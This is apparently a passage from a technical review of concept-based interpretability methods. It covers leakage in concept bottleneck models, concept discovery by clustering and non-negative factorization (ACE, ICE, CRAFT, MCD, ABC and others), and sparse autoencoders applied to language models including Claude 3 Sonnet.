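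In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues produced leakage with two concepts that should have been useless for the task. They trained one network to recognise whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, on pictures of other digits. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept scores. Because the true label for both concepts was always "no", the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69%. The scores varied with the shape of the digit, and the second network had learned to use that variation.

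*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c),$$

where $c$ is the yes-or-no concepts, $\hat c$ is the graded scores, and $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the answer $y$. In the digit experiment the yes-or-no concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty, because odd and even digits were equally common. Predictions that are right 69% of the time leave at most 0.89 bits, so the scores leaked at least 0.11 bits.

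Joint training can make leakage much worse. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade knee x-rays using only one concept each. For one of the ten concepts, a model given the true value had an error of 0.80, and an independently trained model had an error of 0.79. The jointly trained model had an error of 0.44, close to the 0.42 that joint training achieved with all ten concepts, so its single unit must have carried a great deal of information about the grade besides the named concept.

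Another problem is that the bird photographs are labelled by species. People had labelled each photograph separately, but Koh and colleagues considered these labels noisy and replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the collection have black wings, every photograph of a crow gets the label "black wings", even if the wings are out of sight. A network can therefore predict every concept correctly by recognising the species, without detecting the wings.

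In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the species labels disagree with the labels of individual photographs about 18% of the time. A classifier that received only the individual labels identified 37.5% of the birds, while a jointly trained bottleneck model identified 72.6%. Some of the difference could be legitimate, since a network may detect details that a yes-or-no label omits. But when the researchers limited each concept score to a small patch of the picture, the accuracy they could recover from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, which shows that most of the extra information had come from outside the patch.

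Even the model limited to small patches often responded most strongly to the wrong part of the image. When it correctly predicted a head concept, its strongest response was near the head 80% of the time, but for body concepts it was near the body only 18% of the time. The labels were all assigned by species, and the head is a good indicator of species. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body.

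This matters for corrections as well as explanations. If the "wing colour" score reflects the head, an expert who looks at the wing and changes the score gives the network false evidence about the head. Koh and colleagues found that corrections improved accuracy on the birds, but they took the true values from species-level labels, so each correction also contained information about the species.

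### Reducing leakage

One remedy is to replace graded scores with a yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the answer, and accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. The remedy helps much less when the labels themselves identify the species. Saralajew and colleagues recovered the species from a joint model's yes-or-no scores 68.5% of the time, almost as often as from its graded scores (69.0%).

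Independent training prevents the second part of the model from learning to use leaked information, because that part is trained only on true concept labels. However, on the bird photographs, the independent model of Koh and colleagues correctly identified 76.0% of the birds, about four percentage points less than the joint model. Labelling individual photographs and limiting each concept to a small patch also help, but they are expensive or reduce accuracy.

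Concept lists written by language models have not solved the problem. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaced all of a model's concept scores with the true labels. Accuracy rose for three kinds of bottleneck model but fell sharply for Label-free CBM, which had relied on information in its graded scores that the true labels did not contain.

### What a fixed list leaves out

A network may use a concept that isn't on the list. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that Network Dissection can't name a unit that responds to such a concept. A bottleneck model without the concept must either lose accuracy or get the information through leakage.

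Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated the second outcome with artificial data. The answer depended on three independent concepts, but the model had labels for only two. It scored 0.999, while the two true labels alone supported a score of 0.875, so the two named units must have carried information about the third concept. Adding an unnamed unit didn't solve this, because it did not reliably capture the missing concept and the named units still contained information about other concepts.

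Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that since real lists are nearly always incomplete, researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. The proposed training method inserts the true concept values and penalises any errors that remain:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{int}}=\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L_y\big(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\big)\big].$$

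This teaches the model to respond properly to corrections while using other information for whatever the concepts can't explain. In one test, a model with 22 named bird attributes and 500 unnamed units identified 73.3% of the birds, while an independently trained model with only the 22 attributes identified 47.6%. The larger model also responded better to corrections. On average, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted units for each species matched those of the independent model.

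These results are good evidence that corrections can work despite leakage. They are less reassuring about how well the concepts explain the model's predictions, because the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy came from information that the 22 names don't describe. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage would give the same partial explanation and be much less accurate.

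### Adding or substituting discovered concepts

Another response is to let an algorithm supply the missing concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) keeps the named concepts and adds others that the network learns without labels. The combined model was more accurate than an ordinary bottleneck model on both datasets tested, but the paper leaves for future work the problem of making the added concepts understandable.

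Schrodi and colleagues drop the predefined list of concepts. They use the extraction method from CRAFT to find concepts in a trained network's activations, measure how closely each new picture matches every concept, and keep only the best matches. A linear classifier then predicts the class from those matches. On ImageNet, the method kept an average of 42 out of 3,000 concepts per picture, and about five of them accounted for 95% of a typical prediction. Its accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 78.1% for Label-free CBM and 80.9% for the original network. With random concepts in place of the discovered ones, accuracy fell quickly as the researchers allowed fewer concepts per picture, which suggests that keeping only a few limits leakage.

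Ten people with a background in machine learning each compared 20 pairs of explanations, one from this method and one from Label-free CBM. They found the new explanations easier to understand in about two thirds of cases, and preferred Label-free CBM's in about 15%. They only gave their opinions, so the study doesn't show that the new explanations helped them predict the model's behaviour any better.

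Schrodi and colleagues lost the list's main advantage when they gave it up, because someone now has to work out what each concept means. They judged 12 of 100 randomly chosen concepts to be polysemantic. GPT-4o named many concepts well, but it described one that looked like starry skies as "ocean textures". *AnyBottle* (2026) takes a similar approach, selecting from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary the concepts needed to reproduce the original network's behaviour.

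### New words for unfamiliar concepts

Some of a network's concepts may have no name in any human language. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for them. A good new word would be precise but still useful in many situations. They taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes its answers more varied. This shows that a new word can be useful for controlling a model, but not that people can learn an unfamiliar concept from one, because length and variety are already familiar.

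Schut and colleagues (2023) investigated that harder question in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. They searched for concepts in the activations of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and selected some that seemed missing from human games. Four grandmasters tried to solve chess positions based on these concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

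If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in sixteen. The study also had no comparison group, so practice could explain part of the gain. The results make it plausible that leading experts can learn something from a machine's concepts, but four people are too few to show how large the benefit usually is, or whether weaker players would benefit. The study also measured whether the grandmasters could find the right moves, which they might learn to do without being able to put the concept into words.

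## Clustering and factorizing activations

An algorithm can also split a network's activations into parts, which people then name. This way, it can find a concept such as "jersey" without anyone having to think of it first. Most of these methods come from work on image classifiers, and each was designed to fix a flaw in an earlier one.

### ACE: clustering pieces of photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues designed ACE to return concepts that are meaningful, coherent and important. They also say that different people should see the same meaning in a concept's examples, and that these examples should look different from those of other concepts.

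ACE has four steps:

1. Take 50 photographs of a class and cut each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The large segments can contain whole objects, and the small ones contain parts or textures.
2. Resize each segment to the size of picture the network expects, fill the space around it with grey, and record its activation at a late layer.
3. Sort the activations into 25 clusters with k-means, which assigns each activation to the nearest of 25 centres and moves the centres until the assignments stop changing. Keep only the 40 segments closest to each centre, and drop clusters that are very small or come from only a few photographs.
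4. Score the remaining clusters with TCAV.

The third step keeps at most 1,000 of the roughly 7,250 segments that fifty photographs yield. Discarding the outliers makes the clusters look cleaner, but ACE doesn't measure whether the network was using the discarded segments.

Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. They checked 50 training photographs of basketball and found a jersey in 48 of them. They also pasted examples of each class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network assigned more than 80% of these images to the right class, so for these classes it evidently relied more on the pieces than on their arrangement.

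In an intruder test, 30 people saw five images of one concept and one outsider. They identified the outsider 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for concepts from a hand-labelled collection. In a second experiment, 30 people saw four segments of one concept beside four random segments from the same class, and they chose the concept as the more meaningful set 95.6% of the time. They agreed much less when they described the concept in one word. On average, 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

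ACE sometimes returned several concepts that looked like duplicates, such as wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces. Ghorbani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network treated these differently. Later researchers also found that the grey filling can itself affect the network, that resizing hides how large a segment was, and that a segment showing two things can belong to only one cluster.

### ICE: factorizing instead of clustering

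Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) eliminated the segments in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. A late layer of a convolutional network holds a grid of positions, each with its own list of activations. Their method, ICE, factorizes these lists directly, so it needs no cutting or grey filling. An analyst can also reverse the factorization by multiplying the factors together, then feed the result through the rest of the network and measure how far the prediction has moved.

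They used this to compare three ways of splitting the activations. PCA reproduced the network's predictions best, NMF was close behind, and clustering was worst. With 30 or more concepts, classifying pictures from activations rebuilt with PCA or NMF reduced accuracy by only 2 to 5%.

The order changed when people had to use the concepts. Each participant saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and five rows of example pictures from the same class, and had to choose the row showing the same concept. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

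| Network and pictures | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three settings. It also did better than clustering in all three, but that difference was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. The study divided 157 people among nine groups, about 17 per group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Zhang and colleagues clustered grid positions instead of segments, so the middle column isn't a direct test of ACE.

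The participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, people who saw PCA's concepts were right about half as often as those who saw NMF's, but both groups reported an average confidence of 78%.

### Why additive parts are easier to read

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference with a sketch of two concepts, eyes and mouths, and a small calculation shows the same thing. Suppose a layer has three neurons, an eye produces the activation (2, 1, 0), and a mouth produces (0, 1, 2). Three crops of a dog's face show an eye, a mouth, and both. NMF with two concepts gives

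$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&2\\2&2&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows on the left are the three crops. The rows of the last table are the concepts, which are exactly "eye" and "mouth". The table of ones and zeros shows which concepts each crop contains. No other pair of non-negative concepts rebuilds these crops exactly, apart from changes of order and scale.

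PCA first subtracts the average crop, which is (4/3, 4/3, 4/3). It then finds the directions (1, 0, −1) and (1, 1, 1), leaving aside their lengths. They also rebuild the crops exactly. The eye crop, for example, is

$$(2,1,0)=\left(\tfrac43,\tfrac43,\tfrac43\right)+1\cdot(1,0,-1)-\tfrac13\cdot(1,1,1).$$

The first direction is half of "eye minus mouth", and the second is half of "eye plus mouth". A person who looks at the crops that score highest on the first direction will see eyes and may call the direction "eye". But a crop that shows both an eye and a mouth scores 0, and so does a crop that shows neither.

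Clustering has a different problem. With two clusters, the crop that shows both an eye and a mouth has to join either the eye cluster or the mouth cluster. If it joins the eye cluster, that cluster's centre is (2, 1.5, 1), which represents an eye and half a mouth.

NMF avoids both problems because it can only add concepts together, not subtract them. If a concept mixes eyes and mouths, every crop that uses it gets some of both, and no other concept can remove the mouth. The mixed concept therefore can't reconstruct a crop that shows only an eye, so NMF has to represent eyes and mouths as separate concepts.

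This works only if the data include crops that show the parts separately. Without the mouth-only crop, the concepts "eye" and "eye plus mouth" would rebuild the other two crops just as well as "eye" and "mouth", and nothing in NMF favours the second pair. NMF therefore can't be relied on to split the merged concept of stripes and grass if the network's pictures hardly ever show stripes without grass. NMF also needs activations that are never negative. Many image classifiers have such activations because they replace negative numbers with zero, an operation called ReLU.

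### CRAFT: splitting a mixed concept again

CRAFT also uses NMF, but Fel and colleagues went back to factorizing pieces of pictures. They use rectangular crops, which need resizing but no grey filling, and point out that modern classifiers are often trained on crops. They object that ICE can treat grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This seems a less serious fault than ACE's grey filling, since ICE uses the same set of directions at every position.

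A larger problem is that both earlier methods require the analyst to choose a layer in advance. To separate its classes, a classifier tends to represent pictures of the same class more similarly in later layers, so concepts that were distinct in an earlier layer can blend. CRAFT deals with this by recursion. If a concept is hard to understand, the analyst takes the 10% of crops that score highest on it, records their activations at an earlier layer, and runs NMF on those activations. The new factors are sub-concepts of the original concept, and the analyst can split them again in the same way.

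Fel and colleagues tested the recursion on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people, who had to find the one crop out of five that came from a different concept of the same class. The experts found it 70.2% of the time for the original concepts and 74.8% for the sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be chance. The others improved from 61.1% to 67.0%, which was just statistically significant. Both groups also compared a crop with the original concept and one of its sub-concepts, and about three quarters of the time they judged that it fitted the sub-concept better. A narrower group of similar crops will usually look like a better fit, though, which weakens this evidence.

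For importance, CRAFT replaces TCAV's gradients, which can be noisy far from the output, with total Sobol indices. These are the scores that come from randomly weakening the concepts. If a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the codes of each concept $i$, and $Y$ is the resulting output, the index is

$$S_i^T=\frac{\mathbb E_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

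where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the multipliers of all the other concepts. In words, hold the other concepts fixed, see how much the output varies as concept $i$ changes, average this over many settings of the others, and divide by the total variation. If $Y=3M_1+M_2$, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If $Y=M_1M_2$, so that each concept matters only when the other is present, both indices are about 0.57. They add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction. When Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance, the class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with TCAV's.

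CRAFT's last addition is a heatmap for each concept. Drawing one requires knowing how a concept's code changes when a pixel changes. The codes for a new picture come from a search for the non-negative numbers that best rebuild its activation, so there is no simple formula to differentiate. Inverting the table of concepts doesn't help, because the inverse ignores the requirement that codes be non-negative. Fel and colleagues instead differentiate the conditions that the best codes must satisfy, which shows how a small change in the activation changes the codes. They then use the network's gradients to trace this effect back to the pixels. A slower alternative is to cover parts of the picture and recompute the codes.

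The most useful evidence comes from an experiment in which people learned to predict a classifier's answers. The utility score is their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanation. For the husky-or-wolf classifier, CRAFT scored 1.53, compared with 1.34 for Grad-CAM, the best heatmap method, and 1.15 for ACE. By the third session, people who used CRAFT were right 95.5% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those without an explanation. CRAFT scored 1.38 without its concept heatmaps, so seeing where each concept was helped people.

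The advantage didn't carry over to the other two tasks. For a leaf classifier, CRAFT scored 1.15 and the best heatmaps 1.13. For the two kinds of fox, CRAFT scored 0.87, which means people did worse with its concepts than with no explanation. Readable concepts apparently help most when the classifier relies on something simple that people wouldn't otherwise suspect.

### COCKATIEL: the same method for text

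Jourdan and colleagues adapted CRAFT to text in COCKATIEL. Text has no obvious equivalent of an image crop, so the analyst has to choose whether to factorize whole texts, sentences or clauses. Jourdan and colleagues rule out single words because their meaning is usually too vague to explain a prediction. Each excerpt should express a single idea so that the concepts are easy to read.

They also needed non-negative activations, so they added a ReLU to the part of RoBERTa that produces the classification and then fine-tuned the model. Explaining an existing language model this way may therefore require changing it slightly first.

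To check whether the concepts matched human ones, Jourdan and colleagues trained RoBERTa to predict whether a beer review was positive overall. They then compared its concepts with 994 reviews in which people had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. They scored each match by F1, which combines the share of marked words that a concept finds with the share of its chosen words that were marked. With 20 concepts, the best match for appearance scored 69%, but the best match for palate scored only 32%. The average was 47%, compared with 41% for the best rival method. These figures are somewhat inflated because the same annotated reviews were used to find the best match for each aspect. They still show that a network can develop a fairly distinct concept of a beer's appearance without being told that appearance is a separate topic.

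For film reviews, the researchers gave the concepts names such as "middling movie" and "boring/stupid movie". They acknowledge that other people might choose different names, and that they didn't test whether the explanations help anyone predict the model's behavior. They also got much poorer explanations from an older type of network, which they attribute to its weaker predictions.

### MCD: concepts with more than one direction

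All these methods represent a concept by a single direction. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) argue that this can break one concept into many fragments. For example, a network might represent wheels seen from the front and from the side along different directions, with other views in between. MCD therefore lets a concept be a subspace, which contains every combination of several directions.

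To find the subspaces, MCD tries to write each grid position's activation as a combination of as few other activations as possible. Activations in the same subspace can rebuild each other cheaply, so the algorithm groups those that use each other. It then runs PCA within each group to find the main directions, and puts everything outside the concepts into one remainder. An activation $a$ splits in exactly one way into a part for each concept and a part for the remainder:

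$$a=a^1+\dots+a^k+a^\perp,\qquad w\cdot a=w\cdot a^1+\dots+w\cdot a^k+w\cdot a^\perp .$$

Here $w$ is the last layer's weight vector for a class, and the sum equals the class score apart from a constant. This is the guarantee in MCD's full title, and it holds no matter how bad the concepts are. For the empty meadow, the merged concept of stripes and grass contributes 0.96 and the remainder contributes −0.96. The total is correctly zero, but the explanation still shows evidence for a zebra when the picture contains only grass.

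The size of the remainder matters more than the guarantee. Vielhaben and colleagues measure it with a completeness score based on the network's weights instead of its accuracy:

$$\eta_{\mathrm{MCD}}=1-\frac{|w^\perp|^2}{|w|^2},$$

where $w^\perp$ is the part of the weights that lies outside all the concepts. The merged zebra concept would score 0.64.

To reach a score of 0.5 on a version of ResNet50, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts per class, while PCA needed 146.7. This is a real gain, because an explanation with 147 concepts is too long to read. But MCD shortens the list by making each concept more complicated. Its concepts had about 44 dimensions each, or roughly 210 in total, which is more than PCA used. The comparison also leaves out NMF, which Zhang and colleagues had recommended for readability.

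The completeness score depends heavily on the network. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts had a completeness of 0.89 in one ResNet50 and 0.49 in another, which had the same architecture but was trained with a newer procedure and performed slightly better. The number of concepts that is enough to explain one network may therefore be far too small for another.

Vielhaben and colleagues chose not to make the concepts easier to read, arguing that doing so could make a network look more understandable than it is. They concede that the results may confuse non-experts, since networks probably don't rely entirely on features that humans would use.

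### HU-MCD: what readability gained

MCD draws its concept maps by enlarging a coarse grid, which produces blocky regions that may not follow the edges of anything in the picture. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called HU-MCD, which first outlines the objects and parts in each picture with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), then groups the segments into subspaces as MCD does.

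As with ACE, using segments raises the problem of what to put around them. HU-MCD passes a mask through the network along with the picture, so that each layer ignores activations that come only from the hidden area. The mask takes effect after the first layer, because applying it earlier could blur the outline of a small part such as a tyre, and the network might need that outline to recognise the part.

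Grobrügge and colleagues asked 41 people to match a highlighted region to one of five concepts from the same class and to say which concepts they could recognise.

| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region matched to the right concept | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts rated recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognisable and described differently from the others | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |

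People recognised half of MCD's concepts but could hardly match regions to them, because many of the concepts in a class looked alike. An intruder test can show that the examples of a concept resemble each other, but to match regions reliably, people also need the concepts to differ from one another. This may explain why ACE did so badly here after scoring 99% in its own intruder test.

It is less clear whether completeness suffered. The contributions still add up to the class score, but as the meadow example shows, they would with any concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues tested faithfulness by hiding or revealing regions of a picture in order of importance and tracking the network's accuracy. HU-MCD did better than MCD when regions were hidden, and as well or better when they were revealed. These results suggest that the regions HU-MCD ranks as most important matter to the network. They don't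 establish how complete the concepts are, because they don't show how much of the network's weights the concepts leave in the remainder.

The concepts may be readable because of SAM rather than the classifier. SAM learned from outlines that people drew, so it supplies regions that make sense to people whether or not the classifier divides pictures the same way. Grobrügge and colleagues credit it with making the concepts easier to tell apart. The grouping still uses the classifier's activations, so the concepts aren't false. But if the classifier responds to something that crosses the edges of objects, such as the contrast between a frog and the hand holding it, HU-MCD may split it between "frog" and "hand".

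### Letting the activations choose the regions

*Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* (Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, Politecnico di Milano, 2026) introduces ABC, a method that tries to avoid this by using the classifier to decide where to cut. A layer of a convolutional network produces hundreds of maps that show where in the picture each unit responds. ABC groups similar maps and averages each group, which usually leaves three to eight maps per picture. It divides each averaged map into segments and chooses the one that best covers the most active 5% of the map. It then cuts a rectangle around that segment, so areas that don't activate the layer never become examples.

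NMF then finds the concepts. ABC tries different numbers of concepts and keeps the number that makes the examples within each concept most similar. It discards any concept whose examples are still too varied and can merge concepts whose directions are nearly the same. This left 4 to 12 concepts per class.

In a matching game, 216 people saw an example and chose which of three groups of pictures showed the same concept. They scored 94.9% with ABC and 69.3% with CRAFT, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Machine learning experience made almost no difference. When Bianchi and colleagues hid the concepts in order of importance, class scores fell by similar amounts with both methods, although hiding the top concept had a larger effect with ABC.

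The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the choice of regions. CRAFT returned ten concepts per class, some of which overlapped, while ABC had already merged its duplicates and removed its least coherent concepts. Doing the same to CRAFT's output might have closed part of the gap. For "volcano", ABC's coherence filter removed a concept whose examples seemed to have nothing in common. That concept may have been noise or something the network uses that people can't recognise, but removing it raises the readability score either way.

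The remaining concepts could still explain errors. One network labelled a volcano behind a city as a traffic light. The two concepts that contributed most were traffic lights hanging from cables and cars on a road. ABC located the first on the power lines in the photograph.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it decomposes | Main constraint | What people see | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
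| ACE | Activations of image segments | Each segment belongs to one cluster | Segments and their source pictures | Outsider found 99% of the time; 56% used the most common description |
| ICE | Activations at each grid position | No negative numbers | Pictures with a region highlighted | 63–81% correct matches out of five options |
| CRAFT | Activations of rectangular crops | No negative numbers | Crops, with a heatmap for each concept | Predictions 1.53 times as accurate for huskies and wolves, but 0.87 times for foxes |
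| COCKATIEL | Activations of texts or sentences | No negative numbers | Text with coloured words | No user study; partial match with passages that people had marked |
| MCD | Activations at each grid position | A few subspaces and a remainder | Pictures with a region highlighted | 31% correct matches out of five options |
| HU-MCD | Activations of outlined objects and parts | A few subspaces and a remainder | Outlined segments | 70% correct matches out of five options |
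| ABC | Activations of crops around active areas | No negative numbers; varied concepts removed | Crops | 95% correct matches out of three options |

The percentages come from different tasks, networks and pictures, so they can't be used to rank all seven methods. Of these studies, only the CRAFT experiment measured whether people could predict the model's answers.

### Guessing what the pictures share

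The main objection to these methods is that people see a gallery of image crops and have to guess what the crops have in common. Fel and colleagues admit that some of CRAFT's concepts are hard to label and that people may read their own expectations into them. They suggest that image-captioning programs could help by describing the crops, but a caption is also a guess based on the same crops.

A person can pass a matching test with a wrong guess about what the network is responding to. Suppose a gallery for "basketball" contains crops of jerseys, nearly all of which show large numbers, shiny fabric and bare arms. The network might be responding to any of the three, and a person who guesses any one of them will match a new picture of a jersey to the right gallery. The guesses lead to different predictions only for pictures that show some of these features without the others, such as a runner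 with a number pinned to a cotton shirt, and galleries of the highest-scoring crops rarely include such pictures.

Fel and colleagues' reading of "ski pants" in the astronaut photograph is a guess of this kind. Someone else might have labelled the same crops "padded fabric", which would also fit the astronaut's suit. The network's error would then be different, because it would have recognised the material correctly but used it to predict the wrong class.

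## Sparse autoencoders and large dictionaries

The methods in the last section usually explain a class of images with between four and a few dozen concepts. If superposition is common in real networks, a layer represents far more concepts than that, and more than it has neurons. A method that returns fewer directions than neurons would then have to merge many of these concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn a dictionary with many times more entries than the layer has neurons, but it is constrained to use only a few of them for any one input.

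When a dictionary has more directions than the layer has neurons, many different combinations of directions add up to the same activation, and the activation alone doesn't determine which one is right. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues that superposition only benefits a network if its concepts rarely occur together. The right combination should therefore have few active entries, and searching for such combinations may recover the directions the network uses.

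Like clustering and factorization, SAEs don't require researchers to guess the concepts in advance. Researchers studying a network that plays the board game Othello first looked for directions that meant "black piece here" and "white piece here", but the network represented "current player's piece" and "other player's piece". *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) cites this as a mistake that using an SAE would have avoided.

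### One activation, step by step

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a strength $f_i$ for each feature $i$ in the dictionary, and the decoder adds up the feature directions $d_i$ to rebuild the activation:

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat x=c+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

Training adjusts the encoder weights $e_i$, the directions $d_i$ and the constants $b_i$ and $c$ to make the average of this loss small:

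$$\mathcal L=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\| .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without changing the reconstruction.

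The pentagon from Elhage and colleagues' toy models is a small test case. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores five concepts: grass at (1, 0), stripes at (0.31, 0.95), water at (−0.81, 0.59), snow at (−0.81, −0.59) and sand at (0.31, −0.95). An SAE can use these five vectors as its directions. Its encoder weights are the same vectors multiplied by 1.45, every $b_i$ is −0.45, and $c$ is zero.

A photograph that contains only stripes has the activation (0.31, 0.95). Its dot product is 1 with the stripes direction, 0.31 with grass and water, and −0.81 with snow and sand. The encoder multiplies these by 1.45 and subtracts 0.45 to remove the interference between neighbouring concepts. This gives 1 for stripes, 0 for grass and water, and −1.62 for snow and sand, and the ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros. Only stripes is active, at strength 1, and the decoder rebuilds the activation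 exactly.

A photograph with both grass and water has the activation (0.19, 0.59). Its dot product with the stripes direction is 0.62, and the SAE returns stripes at strength 0.45 and no grass or water. Five directions in two dimensions are unusually crowded, and the overlaps can be much smaller in a layer with thousands of neurons. But the SAE relies on concepts seldom occurring together, which explains both its success and this failure.

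The penalty has a side effect as well. If one feature of length 1 could rebuild an activation perfectly at strength 1, the loss at strength $f$ would be $(1-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is smallest at $f=1-\lambda/2$. The strengths therefore come out too low. Later designs limit activity in other ways:

- TopK keeps the $K$ strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others.
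- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and penalises the number of active features instead of their strength.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, and each has to rebuild the activation by itself.

Someone still has to choose $K$ or $\lambda$. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the scores to determine how many features stay active. It subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to 0, choosing the threshold so that the resulting strengths add up to 1. Scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.65, 0.35 and 0, so two features stay active, while scores of 2, 0.9 and 0.1 leave only the first. On activations from the language model GPT-2, this method had a lower reconstruction error than TopK at all four dictionary sizes, for example 0.039 against 0.055 at the largest. However, both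 methods' errors rose and fell several-fold as the dictionary grew, so it is hard to know how much of the gain comes from the design.

### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), which trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a very small language model with one layer of 512 neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and the paper focuses on one with 4,096.

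One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. Removing the feature from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron matched this feature, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

The researchers had picked that feature because it was easy to test. For a fairer comparison, one of them rated 412 ranges of activation from a random sample of 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. The score combined the rater's confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text and the effect on the model's predictions. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater couldn't think of any interpretation. The median for features was 12, and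 the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The difference is large, though it rests on the judgement of one member of the team.

In a larger test, the language model Claude used a description of each feature or neuron to predict which tokens that feature or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

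The 4,096 features also preserved most of the layer's effect on the model's predictions. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions worsened those predictions only 21% as much as deleting the activations did. With 131,072 features, the figure fell to 5.5%.

Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on a middle layer. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features in the largest dictionary were useless, since 65% of them were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

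Some of the others were surprisingly abstract. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. To check whether the SAE had just rediscovered neurons, Templeton and colleagues compared a sample of features with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. In tests that used a language model, random features again scored as more interpretable than random neurons, though later work on neurons has called that result into question.

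### Labels from the strongest examples

Researchers label an SAE's features as they do other extracted concepts, by looking for what the strongest examples have in common. This is easy for the Golden Gate Bridge feature because almost all of its top passages mention the bridge.

Labelling other features takes experiments. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet activated on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short program. The researchers labelled it "errors in code" after further tests. It did not activate when they put the same misspelling into ordinary English, which ruled out a general feature for spelling mistakes. It also activated on division by zero and on invalid inputs, so the label had to cover more than misspellings. A person who had seen only the first example would probably have chosen a label that was too narrow.

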